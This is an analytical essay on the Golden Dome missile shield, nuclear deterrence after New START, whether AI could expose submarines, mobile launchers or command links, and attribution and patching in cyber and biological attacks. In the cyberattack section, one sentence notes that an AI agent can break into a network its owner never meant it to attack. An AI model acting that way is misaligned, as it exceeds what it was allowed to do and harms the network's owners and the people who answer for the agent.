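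The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to defend itself against small attacks, mainly from North Korea. The system it built has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Kari Bingen, a defence analyst, explains in CSIS's *Why Golden Dome for America* that official policy continued to rely on nuclear retaliation to deter Russia and China.

### Golden Dome

President Trump ended that policy with an executive order on 27 January 2025. The project, now called Golden Dome, is supposed to defend the country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, called this a fundamental shift because it is explicitly intended to counter Russian and Chinese strategic forces. The order is also meant to guarantee America's second-strike capability, which requires defending only silos and command posts, not the whole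 population.

The Pentagon puts the shield's cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prices policies for Congress, estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly matching the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. CBO's estimate is about three times as high per year, at $60 billion against $18.5 billion. Most of the gap comes from orbiting interceptors, which account for $743 billion of CBO's total. Without them, its estimate would be about $22 billion a year.

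Space-based interceptors are meant to hit a missile in its boost phase, while the engine is still burning and before it releases warheads and decoys. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's explanation that interceptors must orbit only 300 to 500 km up to reach a missile in time, and at that height they can't stay over one place. CBO calculates that keeping 20 interceptors within reach at all times, enough to take two shots at each of ten missiles at once, requires 7,800 in orbit. The thin air at that height drags each satellite down within about five years, so the United States would need about 30,000 over two decades.

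If the cost rises in proportion, adding the capacity to engage one more missile at the same time would cost about $74 billion. No intercontinental missile costs nearly that much, so this layer fails the test Paul Nitze proposed in the 1980s, that a defence should be cheaper to expand than the attack. CBO's estimate already accounts for the cheap rockets that supporters often say have changed the economics since SDI. It assumes a launch price of $500 per kilogram, lower than today's, and launches make up less than 5 percent of the layer's cost.

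CBO's design also includes 180 long-range interceptors at three ground sites, 192 smaller ones at four others, and 35 regional sites to intercept missiles in the last phase of flight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, the whole system could fully engage an attack by a country like North Korea, but a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it.

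General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says that outside estimates rest on wrong assumptions about its design. His claim is hard to check because the Pentagon has kept the design secret and, according to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), refused CBO's requests for briefings. In September Guetlein described a more modest first stage, due by 2028, which mostly connects systems the military already has. This stage is meant to stop a small attack by a "rogue nation" or a decapitation strike, which El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* defines as a surprise attack on a country's top decision-makers. A second stage, due by 2035, depends on technology that isn't ready, such as directed-energy weapons.

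It is uncertain whether Congress will pay for all this. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $17.5 billion for Golden Dome through a special budget bill and only about $400 million through the ordinary budget (Military Times, *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape*, 2026). In November, a Republican-led Senate committee sharply cut the request in a draft bill and warned that relying on special budget bills threatens the programme's success (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The same week, Golden Dome's deputy director said work was going ahead with 2026 money (Minadeo, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

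Twelve companies have been developing prototype space interceptors, with flight tests due to begin in 2027. By the start of December the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and four others from parts of the competition, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО* (2026). Guetlein has said the Pentagon will abandon the space interceptors if they prove too expensive. Democrats, many of them sceptical of the project, take control of Congress in January.

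### What a limited shield might prevent

The more careful supporters of a shield don't promise that it would stop an all-out Russian attack. Bingen argues that defences can limit damage and raise the threshold for coercion. A speaker in CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* imagines China firing a single missile at the United States during an invasion of Taiwan, to test American resolve. Without a defence, the president would have to either accept the hit or strike back at a nuclear power. A shield that would probably stop the missile gives the president time and a third choice. Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* treats North Korea's and Russia's nuclear threats as the same kind of coercion.

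China could answer such a shield by firing 15 missiles instead of one. Bingen counts this as an advantage because having to escalate that far makes the decision to fire harder, but CBO warns that a shield able to deter small raids might encourage larger attacks. Iran's behaviour supports CBO to some extent, since after its first attack on Israel in 2024 failed, it switched to ballistic missiles alone. But those missiles carried ordinary explosives. A government that fires 15 long-range missiles at the United States can't be sure Washington will wait to find out what they carry, so Bingen's argument is more convincing for a warning shot than for a war already under way.

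North Korea is the other main reason to build a limited shield. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* cites an American intelligence projection that North Korea will have 50 intercontinental missiles by 2035, and argues that North Korea or Iran "might not be deterrable in the classic sense". North Korea's rulers show every sign of wanting to stay in power, so the threat of retaliation probably deters them in ordinary times. A shield is more valuable if they lose control of a missile, or if they expect to be overthrown and have nothing left to protect.

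### Why critics call it both useless and dangerous

A two-part series in War on the Rocks disputes that even a limited shield would work, partly because a limited attack may not be small. North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 intercontinental missiles with several warheads each, and a single Russian submarine acting without orders could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads. CBO's space layer could engage ten missiles. Any missile it missed would release its warheads and decoys into space, and no realistic test has shown that the current homeland system can tell them apart there.

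According to the series, a defender needs at least 75 seconds after launch to detect a missile and be confident enough to fire a boost-phase interceptor. That leaves the interceptor 45 to 75 seconds to reach most current long-range missiles before they stop burning. Some submarine missiles could reach an American city after burning for only about 100 seconds, which leaves 25. Cutting an interceptor's flight time from 60 seconds to 25 shrinks the area it can cover to about a sixth, so the defender would need roughly six times as many satellites. CBO assumed a boost phase of three to five minutes. Against modern missiles that burn faster, its 7,800 satellites may be too few for even ten targets.

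With so little time, no president could help decide whether to fire. Software would have to decide, perhaps in the middle of a crisis, whether a rocket plume came from an attack, a test or a satellite launch. An interceptor fired by mistake at a harmless rocket would kill nobody on the ground, but the rocket's owner might see its destruction as the start of a war.

The second part of the War on the Rocks series argues that even an ineffective shield can provoke rivals, because they respond to what it might become as well as to what it can do now. Their reaction is reasonable, since new missiles and submarines take a decade or more to build, and a government that waited for proof that the shield worked would be too late. Interceptors in orbit could also attack satellites, including the high-orbit satellites that watch for missile launches. Russia or China might therefore try to destroy the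 system before it was finished.

### Defending selected sites only

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment proposes a compromise in the Atlantic Council's *For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome*. He would protect warning radars, national leaders, submarine ports and a short list of civilian sites such as dams and oil refineries, but build no space interceptors. An attacker could no longer hope to use a few well-aimed missiles to cripple the United States' ability to respond, while Russia and China would have less reason to fear for their own deterrents.

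Panda would not defend the 450 American missile silos, because the United States can launch those missiles before incoming warheads arrive. This reasoning is the least convincing part of the proposal. Launching on warning saves the missiles only if leaders decide within minutes from sensor data, and Cold War false alarms are a good reason not to depend on that. The expense of covering 450 silos is a better reason to leave them out.

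He acknowledges that his defences also have a serious technical limit. They could stop cruise missiles and gliders that have slowed down, but the warhead of an intercontinental missile arrives at more than Mach 22, too fast for today's short-range interceptors. A warning radar would still be exposed to the weapon most likely to be aimed at it. Writing for the Atlantic Council, Panda suggests several ways to reduce the problem, including better interceptors, a ban on conventionally armed intercontinental missiles, and passive measures such as hardening, camouflage and mobility. Passive measures work at any warhead speed, and they can't protect a country that strikes first from retaliation against its cities.

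Golden Dome's first stage is closer to this proposal than to the executive order, since it is also meant to protect leaders from a surprise attack. That is unlikely to reassure Russia and China much while the official goal remains a shield against their entire arsenals.

### How Russia and China have responded

Avangard is only one of the new weapons that President Putin presented as an answer to American defences. The others include Sarmat, a heavy missile that can approach the United States from the south; Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone; and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with nearly unlimited range. All of them go around or under defences built to detect ballistic missiles coming from the north. Russia seems to have little reason to want an underwater drone that can destroy coastal cities if it trusts its ordinary missiles to get through.

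As with Avangard, however, Russia did not need these weapons to defeat the existing American system. If four interceptors were fired at each missile, the 44 American interceptors could engage 11 missiles, while Russia has about 330 intercontinental missiles and 192 on submarines, according to an estimate cited by Golden Dome supporters at the Atlantic Council. Besides fear of future defences, prestige and the interests of weapons designers probably influenced Russia's decision to develop them.

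The evidence on China is more mixed. In 2021 China tested a weapon that enters orbit and can come down from an undefended direction, which makes most sense as a way around missile defence. Its arsenal is also growing and is projected to reach 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, according to a Pentagon assessment cited in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). That growth began years before Trump's order, so Golden Dome can't have started it. China may have been reacting to earlier American defences, accurate American conventional weapons, or the prospect of a war over Taiwan. Cancelling Golden Dome would remove only one of those reasons.

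### What the end of New START changes

Until it expired without a replacement in February 2026, the New START treaty limited how Russia could respond to a shield. The United States and Russia could each deploy at most 1,550 strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and each could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms*, 2026).

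Both countries are now free to put more warheads on missiles they already have, which is the cheapest way to defeat a shield. Adding one warhead to each of half of Russia's 522 missiles would create 261 more targets. The 180 long-range interceptors in CBO's design could engage 45, at four per target. Russia could add the warheads fairly quickly, while the interceptor sites would take years to build. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming, so losing them matters less than it seems. Since 2020 each side has had to estimate the other's warheads from its own intelligence, and governments that are unsure tend to assume the worst.

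Moscow offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to a Russian account in Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China refuses to take part, saying its arsenal is much smaller. Russia wants any future talks to take account of British and French weapons, and France plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

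A shield makes talks on limiting warheads harder, because a limit is riskier for a country that expects to lose some of its warheads to interceptors. The United States could offer to limit its defences in return, as it did in 1972, but that would mean giving up the goal of Golden Dome.

### Many small arsenals

The case for a shield is stronger against many small arsenals than against one large one. A shield that can stop 50 warheads could handle an attack from any one of ten countries with 20 warheads each, but a single rival with 200 would get 150 through. Space interceptors have a further advantage because they orbit over every country within a band of latitudes. If another country in that band acquired long-range missiles, the United States would not need more satellites unless several countries fired at once.

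Even so, a shield that stops 95 percent of warheads would probably let through at least one of 20. Small nuclear states can also add missiles and decoys, as CBO expects them to. Terrorist groups and other attackers with the least to fear from retaliation are also the least likely to own an intercontinental missile. They would use a ship, a truck or a drone. Bingen cites Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases as a reason to build Golden Dome, but interceptors in orbit would not have stopped the more than 100 drones, which were launched from inside Russia.

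The next table applies the earlier example to rivals with arsenals of different sizes. A's first strike still destroys 90 percent of the rival's warheads, and its shield still stops 50.

| Rival's warheads | Arrive if the rival strikes first | Survive A's first strike | Arrive in retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **400** | 350 | 40 | 0 |
| **1,000** | 950 | 100 | 50 |
| **1,550** | 1,500 | 155 | 105 |

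A rival with 20 warheads gains nothing by attacking, so the shield makes that relationship more stable, at least if A doesn't use its new safety to start a war. North Korea would still have some deterrent, because its shorter-range missiles can reach South Korea and Japan. A rival with 1,550 warheads, the old New START limit, can retaliate with or without the shield. The danger is greatest when the rival has 400 warheads, because it can destroy A by striking first but may be unable to retaliate if A strikes first. China had roughly this many when the United States announced Golden Dome. With 1,000 warheads, China could retaliate again, even under these pessimistic assumptions about how many would survive.

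Real forces may survive at much higher rates than 10 percent, particularly submarines, unless AI makes them easier to find. But a shield large enough to stop the 50 missiles North Korea may have by 2035 would also worry China. If China builds more weapons in response, the effects could reach India and Pakistan through the chain of rivalries described earlier.

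## Could AI remove the ability to retaliate?

A missile shield threatens a rival's deterrent most when few of the rival's weapons would survive a first strike. In the calculations above, only one in ten did. Nuclear states try to do much better than that by keeping missiles in hardened silos, on trucks that move around and on submarines at sea. To escape retaliation, an attacker has to destroy all of these or cut the communications that carry the order to fire, and AI could help with either task.

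But the attacker has to eliminate all of a rival's nuclear forces at once. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of eliminating all the submarines, and the same chance for the mobile launchers and for the silos. If these chances are independent, it has an 86 percent chance of eliminating all three, which leaves about one chance in seven of nuclear retaliation. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real targets, so the 95 percent figure would be a guess.

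### Silos are already vulnerable

Lieber and Press (2017) make the best-known argument that retaliation is becoming less secure, and it does not depend on recent AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, they argue that accurate weapons and better sensors are undermining the two main ways of protecting nuclear forces, hardening and hiding them. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center summary of the article, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017.

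If each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its silo, an attacker that aims one warhead at each of 200 silos leaves about 20 intact. With two warheads per silo it leaves about two, and with three it destroys them all roughly 82 percent of the time. Press (2023) explains in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that attackers could once use at most two missile warheads per target, because the first explosions might destroy later arrivals. Better accuracy has greatly reduced that problem. It also allows smaller warheads, since halving the average miss distance lets a warhead with an eighth of the explosive power destroy the same target.

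Unless a government is willing to launch its silo missiles on warning, it depends on weapons the attacker can't find.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. In a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, say AI might make them easier to find. Software could combine faint signals from sonar, from sensors that detect how a steel hull disturbs the magnetic field, and from radar satellites that look for wakes. Underwater drones could then follow whatever it found.

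Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more optimistic about finding submarines. He proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to detect their wakes, and another that uses lasers to detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. The physics of wakes is a serious problem for the radar satellites. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculate that a fast submarine near the surface raises waves of only 10 to 20 cm. A satellite might detect these if it were already pointed at the right area, but its images are about ten times coarser when it scans a wide area. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves.

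Pimpale accepts that only underwater drones could follow submarines continuously. The number needed depends heavily on each drone's detection range. If submarines could be anywhere in 20 million square kilometres of ocean, then, ignoring overlaps, covering that area would take about 16,000 drones with a 20 km range or about 250,000 with a 5 km range. A submarine quiet enough to halve the detection range therefore forces the hunter to buy four times as many drones, all of which need power and a way to report detections.

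Hunters can sometimes find submarines by watching only part of the ocean. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic, and they were noisier than American ones. According to Press, the United States was at times during the Cold War trailing all of them, often without the Soviet Union knowing how exposed it was. He calls submarines "fail-deadly" because a breakthrough can turn the safest part of an arsenal into the most vulnerable without warning. He also criticises studies that test each new sensor alone, since the American method combined several kinds of sensor with years of watching where submarines went.

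The Soviet case does not show that every fleet is equally exposed. In the exchange *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to doubt the survival of American missile submarines, which are quieter than the Soviet ones were and sail straight into open ocean.

The side whose submarines are being hunted can also respond by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers, jamming the attacker's sensors, or keeping its submarines near home, where its own sensors and ships can protect them. Missing one submarine could be disastrous for the attacker, because it might carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

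### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks. Crews can hide the trucks in tunnels or under bridges and netting, and move them at night or under cloud. Camera satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, and Fetter and Sankaran say both conditions hold over land about 30 percent of the time. Radar satellites work in the dark and through cloud, but MacDonald (2021) simulated constellations of them and found that tracking the launchers would take 50 or more satellites, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total.

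Miniaturisation has so far made radar surveillance harder to shoot down, but not much cheaper. Small commercial radar satellites from the Finnish company ICEYE cost $5–10 million each, while a 2007 study by the Congressional Budget Office put each extra large military one at about $1 billion. But the small ones survey an area about 100 times more slowly, so matching one large satellite would take 100 of them, at a cost of $0.5–1 billion.

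AI would mainly help by searching the images. Satellites already collect more data than analysts can examine, and a government can train image-recognition software on pictures of launchers from military parades. But launchers are much rarer than trucks. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 200,000 similar trucks, and the software recognises 99 percent of launchers while mistaking 1 percent of trucks for them. It finds 99 launchers, misses one, and raises about 2,000 false alarms. To reduce the false alarms to 100, it would have to mistake only one truck in 2,000 for a launcher.

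The target also keeps moving. A launcher driving at 40 km/h can be anywhere within 10 km of where it was detected 15 minutes earlier, an area of about 314 square kilometres, though roads limit where it can go. If AI cuts the delay between detection and impact to five minutes, the area shrinks to about 35 square kilometres. If the crew drives twice as fast, the area quadruples. The attacker has to sustain this short delay for every launcher at the same time.

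Software can also overstate its own accuracy. Fetter and Sankaran describe an American air force program that recognised missiles well until testers changed the viewing angle. After that, it was right about 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent success. That test became public in 2021 and image recognition has improved since, but an attacker still can't train software on tricks that its rival saves for a war. In the 1980s, for example, the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked exactly like an ordinary articulated lorry. Even more cheaply, a state could surround each real radio transmitter with hundreds of decoys and use AI to make their traffic sound authentic.

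Press replies that machine learning is good at finding faint patterns in noise and will improve as it trains on more data. He is probably right that it will improve. But MacDonald concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to undermine mobile missiles, because the countermeasures were cheap or already available.

### Cutting the command links

Instead of destroying the weapons, an attacker could try to stop the launch order from reaching them. In the United States, the order depends on a network of more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, and command posts on the ground and in aircraft. Some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them, and AI cannot remove that protection.

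AI could change hacking, which Winter-Levy considers the most uncertain part of the problem. Goldstein and Salib, two academics who study AI and law, point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that nobody can hack American nuclear weapons directly, because they are not connected to a network. They add that the systems transmitting launch orders might be vulnerable. An attacker would have to stay undetected inside some of its rival's best-protected networks, and it could not test its software on them because the test might look like the start of a war. Even a hack that only delayed the order could help an attacker that needed another half hour to destroy the launchers.

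Even an attack that destroyed a country's leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. Russia has Perimeter, a Cold War system for passing launch authority down the chain of command.

States can make communication links harder to cut. Fetter and Sankaran suggest using large constellations of small communication satellites as a backup for the few big military ones. With 30,000 satellites in low orbit, about two dozen would be high above the horizon from any point on Earth, and the owner could replace losses with new launches. Such a network would have its own software flaws, so it is more useful alongside separate systems than as a replacement for them.

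### How fast attackers and defenders can move

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. They compare how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage with how quickly threatened states adapt. Ocean sensors and missile defences take years to build, and rivals can see them coming. Many countermeasures need no advanced technology. The main exception is software that gets more out of data a state already collects, because a rival might not notice the improvement until too late. Very rapid AI progress would make this more likely.

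In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work on national security at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, are less confident that defenders can keep up. Construction of the first new American missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. AI might find weaknesses in these systems faster than the government can fix them. This is a good argument against depending on a few expensive systems for fifty years, but it applies less to decoys, new patrol routes and extra radios, which a government can introduce in months.

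Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. A country with a large AI lead could then build satellites, drones and interceptors faster than its rival could build countermeasures. His evidence includes the financial accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and about another fifth on administration. If AI made all of that free, the remaining cost would still be 31 to 51 percent of the original, a two- to threefold reduction. To reach a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut production costs by two-thirds to four-fifths.

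That is possible, since production costs include engineers' time and components that are expensive mainly because of testing and design. But it is a much stronger assumption than assuming AI can automate office work. His missile defence example requires an even stronger one, that the cost of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000 while the missile it must stop costs $1 million. That is a hundredfold reduction, and a tenfold one would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile.

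Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, has predicted that superintelligent systems could locate a rival's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib think this is possible but far from obvious, because nuclear weapons are simple, hidden and widely scattered. They argue that if deterrence survives, a country with artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) could win more proxy wars but still could not dictate terms to a nuclear rival.

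| | Research | Manufacture and deployment | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lieber and Press** | Steady progress, with no AI breakthrough required | Much of the technology is already in service | Strong states can protect their forces, while weaker ones struggle |
| **Winter-Levy and Lalwani** | Fast, but probably gradual | Slow and mostly visible | Deterrence survives, at the price of arms races |
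| **Pimpale** | AI does most engineering by the mid-2030s | Far cheaper and quicker for the country with the AI lead | The leader may be able to disarm its rival |
| **Goldstein and Salib** | AGI may arrive within a few years | Left open | Uncertain, with dangerous precautions if states feel threatened |

Pimpale's scenario requires the most to go right for the attacker. AI has to transform manufacturing as well as design, the attacker's lead has to last for years, and the rival has to fail to respond with cheap countermeasures. All of this is possible, but a leader would still have to risk the country on software that nobody had tested in a real attack.

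Strategists also disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy all of a rival's warheads. If the rival has 300, a strike that destroys 90 percent leaves 30, and one that destroys 98 percent leaves six. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing twenty cities and losing two. Most academic theorists of mutually assured destruction see little difference, because either would be a catastrophe. The academics are probably right in calm times, but in a crisis, a leader who already expects war may act on the difference. AI could therefore make first strikes more tempting even if it never enables an attacker to destroy every warhead.

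### What fear of disarmament can do

A state that fears losing its deterrent may react even if the technology it fears never works. It may build more warheads or take risky precautions, such as launching on warning or letting officers in the field decide whether to fire. Goldstein and Salib mention more extreme options, such as "dead hand" systems that would launch automatically unless someone kept cancelling the order.

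The false alarms of the Cold War show why launching on warning is dangerous. If a country has two serious false alarms a year and its leaders mistake one in a thousand for a real attack, the chance of an accidental launch over twenty years is about 4 percent. If shorter decision times raise the error rate to one in a hundred, the chance rises to about 33 percent.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to adopt dangerous automation. A government that expects to lose everything within minutes has more reason to let software speed up its decision than one that knows its submarines will survive and so has time to check an alarm. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov,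 correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future Petrov might trust the machine instead. He cites experiments in which people using a good but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid had missed, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

Horowitz acknowledges that there is little evidence yet on how nuclear states will use AI, so his claim is a prediction. It fits the United States, which has secure submarines and stated in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. It fits Russia less well, because Russia has pursued the Poseidon underwater drone despite having a large and varied arsenal. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's conventional weakness relative to the United States, which suggests that confidence in retaliation is only one factor.

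He also thinks AI could make nuclear decisions safer if it recognised launches sooner and gave leaders more time. That depends on people knowing when to trust the AI. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, but Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that nuclear states have no agreed definitions or way of enforcing the principle. Humans would still technically be in control if a president had only three minutes to approve a computer's recommendation.

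### Small arsenals are easier to find

Countries with few launchers have the most reason to worry. The earlier calculation gave an attacker's chance of destroying all of ten weapons. The table extends it to larger arsenals, again assuming that the attacker has the same chance of destroying each weapon and that the outcomes are independent.

| Launchers | 95% chance against each | 99% chance against each | 99.9% chance against each |
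|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| **50** | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| **200** | almost zero | 13% | 82% |

Raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 95 to 99 percent barely threatens a country with 200 launchers, but seriously threatens one with 50. In reality, these chances are not independent. Software that can detect launchers under one kind of camouflage may find all the launchers hidden that way, and one unexpected trick may save many launchers at once.

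Small nuclear states usually have other disadvantages. A country the size of North Korea has fewer roads to search than Russia, and surveillance aircraft outside its borders can see farther into it. It also has less money for quiet submarines and warning satellites. Lieber and Press therefore expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear states to grow. But size alone doesn't determine whether a state can retaliate. Britain relies entirely on submarines and normally has only one on patrol, but that submarine is very hard to find. Weaker states can also get help. Fetter and Sankaran think Russia or China might teach North Korea how to fool American software.

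Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted by automation than other states. If so, AI could first raise the risk of nuclear war where a great power has only a modest chance of disarming its opponent. A stronger state may see its improved surveillance as protection against a reckless neighbour, while the neighbour may respond by delegating launch authority to lower-ranking officers.

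### Protecting retaliation without threatening others

Lieber and Press recommend that the United States improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces, partly because this could deter a war or limit the damage if one came. The United States would get those benefits, but its rivals would feel more threatened and respond with more weapons and faster launch procedures. Measures that only protect a state's own weapons from attack avoid this problem.

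Concealment is the clearest example. If a state moves 20 missiles among 200 identical shelters, an attacker that can't tell which ones are occupied has to hit all 200. The empty shelters can't attack anybody, and neither can quieter submarine engines, netting, tunnels or decoy trucks. Decoys make it harder to verify limits on launchers, though inspectors could count the real missiles before the state disperses them.

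Having several types of nuclear forces also helps, because a breakthrough against submarines would not make silos more vulnerable. Press argues that a mixture of mobile and hardened forces can survive without launch on warning or a major build-up. For a rich country with a limited defence budget, he suggests some combination of cruise missiles on attack submarines, aircraft in hardened shelters, and mobile land-based missiles. Mixing forces is safer for other states if the new weapons replace old ones, because a rival may see additional accurate missiles as aimed at its silos.

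Sensors and anti-satellite weapons are harder to classify. Listening devices near a country's own submarine ports protect its fleet, but spreading them across the ocean threatens other countries' submarines. A weapon that blinds the satellites tracking mobile launchers may also blind the ones that warn of nuclear attack, so using it in a crisis could cause the panic it was meant to prevent.

Better communications raise fewer doubts. If a government can send a launch order through several separate channels that run on different software, an attacker has less to gain from a surprise strike on headquarters. Keeping nuclear links separate from those that direct conventional forces lets a rival attack the conventional links without appearing to start a nuclear war. Lalwani also recommends that governments search their own nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit. Governments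 can examine their networks openly and repair what they find, while an intruder has to work in secret and may lose access with the next update.

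## Can defence replace retaliation when the attacker is unknown, as in cyberattacks and engineered disease?

Nuclear retaliation requires weapons that survive an attack and a known target. The victim of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may keep every missile it has and still not know whom to punish, or even whether anyone attacked it. An attacker can then expect little punishment, so the defender has to reduce the attacker's chance of success or what the attacker gains from success.

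### Why punishment is weak

Hackers usually work through other people's computers, so the first address an investigator finds is seldom the attacker's. Governments can often identify the attacker, but it may take them months. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya struck businesses in Ukraine and then spread around the world. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, puts the damage at over $10 billion. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018. The United States responded with sanctions and, in 2020, charged six officers whom Russia is unlikely ever to hand over. Even though governments eventually identified the attacker, the punishment was tiny compared with the damage.

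AI may make attribution harder. Investigators recognise intruders partly by their tools and habits, and those clues are less useful when many attackers use the same free software. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has recorded several incidents since September 2026 in which attackers used autonomous programs designed to test an organisation's own security, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Anyone can download some of these programs. But AI may also help investigators compare traces from thousands of incidents, so its net effect on attribution is unclear.

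An AI agent can break into a network that its owner never meant it to attack. Retaliation can't deter an attack that nobody decided to make, although owners may be more careful if they expect to pay for the damage.

Investigators of a disease outbreak first have to work out whether it is natural. Even when they know it isn't, finding the culprit can take years. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI did not publicly name its suspect, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, until 2008, after he had killed himself. A panel of independent scientists later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

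A contagious pathogen carries its own deterrent because it may infect the attacker's own people, whether or not anyone identifies the attacker. This risk should restrain governments and groups with followers to protect, but not someone who wants everybody to suffer. It hardly applies to anthrax, which doesn't normally spread from person to person.

### From a software flaw to an installed repair

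When a software developer or a friendly researcher finds a flaw before an attacker does, the developer writes a repair, called a patch, checks that it breaks nothing else and releases it. Every user then has to install it. An attacker who finds the flaw first can exploit it until somebody notices.

Releasing the patch starts a second race. Anyone can compare the old program with the repaired one, see what changed, and build an attack on users who haven't installed the patch yet. Suppose attackers need t days to do this, and half of the remaining machines install the patch every h days. The share of machines still exposed when the attack is ready is

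**2^(−t/h)**

| Half of the remaining machines install the patch every | Exposed if attackers need 14 days | Exposed if attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| **30 days** | 72% | 98% |
| **7 days** | 25% | 91% |
| **1 day** | almost none | 50% |
| **6 hours** | almost none | 6% |

If AI cuts the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from 14 days to one, a defender that patches half of its remaining vulnerable machines each week will have 91 percent of them exposed when the attack comes, up from 25 percent. To return to 25 percent, it would have to patch half of the remaining machines every 12 hours. Exposure depends only on the ratio of attack time to patching time, so AI that speeds up both sides equally leaves it unchanged.

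But defenders will find it hard to speed up every step. AI can draft a patch quickly, but a hospital still has to check that the patch won't disable a scanner, and then find a time to switch the scanner off. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England by using a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that in December 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" and to take old systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them. The formula assumes that every machine gets the patch eventually, but many never do. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* notes that the energy sector still runs systems that weren't designed to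 be connected to the internet. Switching them off may also shut down whatever they control.

### Why defenders might win in the long run

Software defenders own the system under attack and can change it, an advantage that a city under missile attack lacks. A developer can search its own source code, the human-readable text of a program, for flaws, while attackers of closed software usually see only the finished product. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that results from tests in which AI models analyse source code do not reliably carry over to systems whose code the attacker can't see. Developers of open-source software don't have this advantage in access, because anyone can read their code.

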